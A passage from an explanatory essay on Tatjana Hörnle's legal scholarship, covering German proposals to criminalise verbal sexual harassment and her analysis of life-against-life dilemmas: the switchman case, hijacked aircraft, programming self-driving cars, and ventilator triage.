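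Neither fits easily. The woman does not want sex with this man, but her behaviour seems to show the opposite. In 2016 Hörnle described surprise as an attacker acting too quickly for the victim to react, whereas this woman has time to react but does not know a crucial fact. Hörnle's 2015 wording might have covered the case more simply, since it is obvious to the intruder that the woman has not consented to sex with him. A detailed list is clearer, but it can leave out cases its drafters did not foresee.

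The other article discusses whether Germany should create an offence of verbal sexual harassment. The state of Lower Saxony had proposed one in 2024, because section 184i requires touching and the offence of insult rarely applies. In 2017, for example, the Federal Court of Justice found neither harassment nor insult in the case of a 65-year-old man who had followed an eleven-year-old girl and told her that he wanted to touch her genitals, as the legal news site Jurios reports in *Ich will dir an die Muschi fassen* (2026).

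Rath (2026) reports in *Ausweitung des Sexualstrafrechts* that Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig published a draft law on 2 November 2026. It would punish sexual remarks and gestures with up to a year in prison or a fine if they are likely to intimidate or pressure the person they are aimed at. Clumsy compliments would remain legal, but the ministry's examples of punishable conduct include persistently following a woman at night while shouting sexual remarks.

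Hörnle's article predates the draft, and its title is a question, so it does not count as an endorsement. Her earlier positions fit the draft's limits fairly well. In 2016 she wanted tactless advances to stay outside the criminal law, and on religious offences she distinguishes between threats to people's safety and remarks that merely upset them. A test based on intimidation draws a similar distinction. It is less clear that she would accept punishing a remark that is only "likely" to intimidate, since a court could then convict someone whose listener was not frightened.

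Many people think the draft is too weak, though Rath (2026), in *Verschärfung des Sexualstrafrechts*, would rather tighten the law later than go too far now. Schebitz (2026) reports in *Catcalling strafbar?* that associations of lawyers and judges have attacked the plan to punish verbal harassment. *Die geplante Einführung der Strafbarkeit nichtkörperlicher sexueller Belästigungen*, an earlier article published by the Humanistische Union, questions the promises of a criminal law centred on victims. That criticism is also relevant to Hörnle's own theory of punishment.

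## How did life-against-life dilemmas enter her work, and what does she conclude?

Hörnle's focus on victims' rights is hardest to apply when someone will die whatever anyone does, because each possible victim has a claim to survive. Her first article on such dilemmas appeared in 2007, a year after the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law on hijacked aircraft. She later wrote about self-driving cars and hospitals without enough ventilators.

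### The switchman

The criminal law scholar Hans Welzel published the standard German example in 1951. A runaway goods wagon is racing downhill towards a full passenger train. At the last moment, a railway official throws a switch and sends the wagon onto the only siding, where men are unloading another wagon. Three of them die, as the official foresaw, and the passengers live.

The official has killed three people intentionally, so he needs a defence. He cannot rely on self-defence because the workers attacked nobody. Section 34 seems to fit better, since the passengers were in immediate danger and he had no other way to save them. But the passengers' interest would also have to substantially outweigh the workers'. Almost all German scholars refuse to weigh human lives by quality or number (Wörner 2019, *Der Weichensteller 4.0*), so for them it makes no difference whether the train held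 four passengers or fifty.

Section 35 does not excuse the switchman either, because the passengers are strangers to him. However, courts and scholars recognise an unwritten excuse for people who break the law in a tragic situation with no way out, and the switchman is the standard example. The diversion is still unlawful, so a worker who saw him reach for the switch could lawfully knock him down, though everyone on the train might then die. If the switchman had done nothing, he would have acted lawfully.

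Hörnle doubts that the statute supports this result as firmly as German textbooks suggest. In *Matar para salvar muchas vidas* (2010), the Spanish version of a 2008 essay, she concedes that section 34 uses "interest" in the singular, which may imply an abstract comparison of one life with another. But lawyers readily count people in milder cases. If a man snatches an annoyed passer-by's phone to call a doctor to an accident, nobody objects if he cites the number of people hurt.

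Many British and American philosophers start from the opposite intuition, that the official may obviously throw the switch. They then have to explain why a surgeon may not kill a young man who is in hospital for a minor operation and use his organs to save five patients. Everyone who discusses this case condemns the surgeon.

Hörnle distinguishes three perspectives on such cases. A neutral observer compares the outcomes, as utilitarians do. An actor-focused view centres on the situation of the person who has to decide, and a victim-focused view on the right of the workers or the young man to fend off interference. The switchman and the surgeon would both be right to act if only outcomes counted, and both wrong if the victims had a strict right against interference. Treating the two differently therefore requires a further reason, perhaps in the way each brings about a death.

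She wrote the essay for a volume honouring Rolf Herzberg, who had told her that excuses were the wrong way to resolve such dilemmas. He thought excuses should cover only personal deficits and standard kinds of pressure, such as fear for one's own life. Herzberg argued that if the law spares someone punishment because of the lives he saved, it should call the act justified. Hörnle disagrees and would excuse people in grave moral dilemmas even where section 35 does not apply. An excuse lets a court spare the switchman punishment without telling the families that he was entitled to kill the workers.

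### Hijacked aircraft

A German law of January 2005 allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it against human lives and nothing else could stop them. Lepsius (2006) calls this the "ultimate counter measure" in *German Court Shoots Down Anti-Terror Law*. On 15 February 2006 the Constitutional Court struck the law down. The judges held that a state which kills innocent passengers to save others treats them as objects and strips them of their rights. They found such a law inconceivable under the constitution's guarantee of human dignity.

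The judges held that the constitution protects a short life as fully as a long one, so it did not matter that the passengers probably had only minutes to live. They also refused to assume that the passengers would agree to die. Hörnle accepts this point because, although some or even many passengers might agree, nobody can suppose that all would. The judges also doubted that officials on the ground could know in time what was happening on board. Hörnle sets that problem aside to test the principle, and assumes that the hijackers' plan is known for certain.

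In *Hijacked Airplanes* (2007), Hörnle's answer depends on who shoots down the plane. If a private citizen shoots it down over empty fields to protect people elsewhere, she argues that he commits a criminal wrong, because the danger to those people does not cancel the passengers' right not to be killed by him. But she thinks a court should excuse him.

State officials are in a different position because the state must not kill the passengers but must also protect the people at the target from attack. Hörnle calls the passengers' claim a defensive right and the other group's claim a protective right. Officials cannot respect both, and she argues that an appeal to rights cannot settle the conflict because each group can make one. She thinks officials may then legitimately save the greater number.

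She defended the same conclusion in a second article in 2009, stressing that officials must take both groups' claims equally seriously. This is her main disagreement with the court, which accepted that the state has a duty to protect life but held that it has wide discretion in how to do so and may use only means the constitution allows. If the court is right, the passengers' claim takes priority, and the number of lives on each side cannot decide the matter.

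Her argument needs a limit, too. Five patients who need organs also have a claim to the state's protection, and counting lives would favour giving them the young man's organs. One could reply that the young man is in no danger until the surgeon picks him, whereas the passengers are already part of the attack. This reply depends on how the victims came to be at risk, so the number of lives saved cannot be decisive on its own.

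Some theorists who defend the ruling object to a different proposal, that an individual official could still plead justification even though the state cannot authorise the shooting. They argue that anyone who claims a justification is exercising a power that ultimately belongs to the state, so an official cannot have a permission that the constitution denies the state. This is a good reason not to use section 34 to justify what the court ruled out. The argument has less force against Hörnle, because she thinks the court was wrong about what the state may do.

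The court left open whether a pilot who fired anyway would be guilty of a crime. Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* (2015) is about such a pilot, who shoots down an airliner with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a football stadium. The audience acts as the jury. When German television showed a film version in 2016, about 87 per cent of the viewers who voted acquitted him. They could only choose between guilty and not guilty, so the vote does not show whether they thought he had acted rightly or merely found his decision forgivable.

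### Programming a car in advance

In 2018 Hörnle turned to self-driving cars with Wolfgang Wohlers, a criminal law professor in Basel. In *The Trolley Problem Reloaded*, Wohlers and Hörnle (2018) ask how manufacturers should program such cars for life-against-life dilemmas. She returned to the subject in her chapter for Gless and Whalen-Bridge.

In the chapter's main example, a car cannot stop in time to avoid two people on the road directly in front of it, and one person is on the pavement. A human driver can either stay on course and kill the two or swerve and kill the one. German doctrine strongly favors passivity, so a driver who swerves risks punishment even though fewer people die.

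Hörnle argues that for a programmer, the difference between acting and remaining passive "dissolves completely". When writing the code, the programmer can instruct the vehicle to swerve or to stay in its lane, and neither instruction is more passive than the other.

The change also removes an excuse. Section 35 may excuse a father who steers into a pedestrian to save himself and his daughter, since he acts out of fear and attachment. A programmer who instructs every car to protect its passengers, whatever the harm to people outside, is in no acute distress when making that decision, so the reason for excusing the father does not apply.

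This does not settle which option the programmer should choose. Neither Mitsch nor Wörner, two critics who discuss the 2018 article, attributes to it a fixed rule for the case. Mitsch (2018), in *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, cites it among works that consider permitted risk, the idea that people do not act wrongly by taking part in a useful activity, such as ordinary road traffic, merely because it sometimes kills. Wörner reports that the article proposes discussing dilemmas case by case and taking account of surveys, including votes like those on *Terror*. In 2024 Hörnle still called it "an interesting question" whether moving the decision from driver to programmer changes the legal answer. She seems to conclude that the usual German objection to swerving loses its main support, but not that there is a duty to swerve.

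Wörner thinks the objection still holds. In her example, five teenagers run into the road, and the car can avoid them only by running over a mother and child. To save the teenagers, a programmer has to write a command to swerve, which amounts to a command to kill the other two. The programmer can respect the mother's and child's rights by not writing it. Wörner admits that this result is unsatisfying, but she considers it the only lawful one. She adds that programmers apply the law rather than make it, and that after the airliner ruling even parliament could not permit them to sacrifice bystanders.

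A self-driving car needs instructions even to stay in its lane, so staying there is also the result of a decision. This weakens Wörner's argument, and Hörnle is more persuasive on this point. Wörner's constitutional objection is harder to answer. If the state may not authorise a pilot to kill some people to save more, it is difficult to see why it may authorise a manufacturer to do so.

One possible answer is that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued in 2015 that people could accept a rule that lowers everyone's risk. If three pedestrians are equally likely to be in any of the three positions, each has a two-in-three chance of dying if the car stays on course and a one-in-three chance if it swerves. The pilot, by contrast, knows which people he will kill. But the calculation works only if the risks are shared evenly.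 Someone who rarely leaves the pavement would be safer with a car that never swerves.

Ivó Coca-Vila, who now works with Hörnle on climate protest, objects to programming cars simply to minimise overall harm. In a 2018 article he argued that the first legal question is who has to bear a danger, because a person keeps their rights even when a larger group would benefit from overriding them. In the example, he would ask why the two people were on the road and whether anything entitled them to shift the danger onto someone on the pavement.

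Mitsch imagines a self-driving car that must hit either a four-year-old who has run after a ball or the child's mother, who is desperately signalling that it should hit her. A human driver could understand her gesture, and Mitsch thinks her consent could help to justify sparing the child. He doubts that a car could recognise her gesture, or tell a robber with a gun from a police officer making an arrest. Wohlers and Hörnle also doubt that software could judge who is responsible for a dangerous situation.

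Mitsch also points out that section 34 requires a present danger, and there is none while the programmer is at work; Wohlers and Hörnle agree. The section therefore fits programmers badly even if one is willing to count lives, which may explain the interest in permitted risk. Wörner would apply permitted risk to accidents that remain possible after careful programming, but not to dilemmas, where the programmer has deliberately built a death into the system.

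Self-driving cars may also weaken the legal position of people outside them. Mitsch describes a lorry driver who sees a driverless car heading for an unconscious man and rams the car, killing its passengers. The lorry driver might be able to plead defence of another person if a careless human had been driving the car. But that defence requires an unlawful attack by a human being, and the passengers may have been asleep or reading. On Mitsch's analysis, the unconscious man loses a protection he would have had against an ordinary car.

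### The German rules for self-driving cars

In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. It rejected any choice between victims based on personal features such as age or sex, and it ruled out offsetting one life against another. But it said that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. Under its rules, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice others who have no part in them. The commission, like Hörnle, would therefore reject a car that always puts its passengers first.

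Parliament followed some of this advice in 2021, when it allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The Road Traffic Act requires them to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life priority over other interests. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. A manufacturer therefore may not program a car to spare a child and hit a pensioner.

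The act does not specify whether the car may take the number of people at risk into account. That number is not a personal characteristic, so a rule in favour of the two pedestrians on the road might be compatible with the wording. Someone who follows the airliner ruling would answer that the constitution forbids such a rule anyway. Kirchmair (2023) writes of the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas in the act in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. Hörnle's question about programmers therefore remains open under German law.

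### Ventilators

In spring 2020, German doctors feared they would have more Covid patients than ventilators. If two patients arrive together and only one ventilator is free, the doctor has a duty to treat each but can treat only one. German lawyers generally accept that the doctor acts lawfully in choosing one and letting the other die.

Lawyers speak of ex-post triage when one patient is already on the ventilator, another with a better chance of survival arrives, and the doctor can save the new patient only by disconnecting the first. Many treat this like throwing the switch, including the German Ethics Council, which said in March 2020 that disconnecting the first patient could not be lawful but that a doctor who did so for reasons of conscience could expect leniency.

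Hörnle published a short article on the allocation of ventilators the following month. She then edited *Triage in der Pandemie* (2021, extended edition 2024) with the legal scholar Stefan Huster and her fellow director Ralf Poscher. In her own chapter, she examines whether ex-post triage is a punishable killing. Her *List of Publications* (2025) also includes a 2022 article in which she calls on parliament to permit it and a 2023 article on the reasons for doing so. She thus goes further than the Ethics Council, which suggested leniency for doctors who perform it.

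Her argument about state officials may help to explain why. A bystander at a railway switch has no special duty to the passengers, but a hospital doctor is responsible for both patients. If the doctor leaves the ventilator with the first patient, the second can complain that he will die because he arrived an hour late. If the doctor moves it, the first can complain that the doctor took away the machine keeping her alive. Hörnle's approach to hijacked aircraft suggests that the doctor should take both complaints equally seriously.

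It is harder to decide by the number of lives saved here, because each choice is between one patient and another, and the numbers differ only over many cases. Suppose ten patients on ventilators each have a 20 per cent chance of survival, and ten new arrivals would each have an 80 per cent chance with the same machines. Leaving the machines where they are would save about two people, and moving them would save about eight. But if machines could be moved this way, patients would have to fear losing their treatment whenever someone healthier came in, and people with disabilities or chronic illnesses would have most reason to worry. In 2024 Hörnle published an essay on the broader question of whether rejecting consequentialism is a convincing maxim in catastrophes.

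In December 2021 the Constitutional Court ordered parliament to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. The health ministry at first considered allowing ex-post triage under strict conditions, but dropped the idea after protests. In late 2022 parliament passed a law that required doctors to decide by patients' current, short-term chances of survival and prohibited them from reallocating a ventilator that a patient still needed.

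Doctors challenged the law, and in the autumn of 2025 the Constitutional Court declared the triage rules void. It found that the rules interfered with doctors' professional freedom and that the federal states, not the federal parliament, had the power to enact them. The ruling removed the federal ban on ex-post triage but did not make the practice lawful. Without a valid special rule, the general law of homicide applies to a doctor who disconnects one patient to save another, and so does the dispute about section 34 that began with the switchman case.
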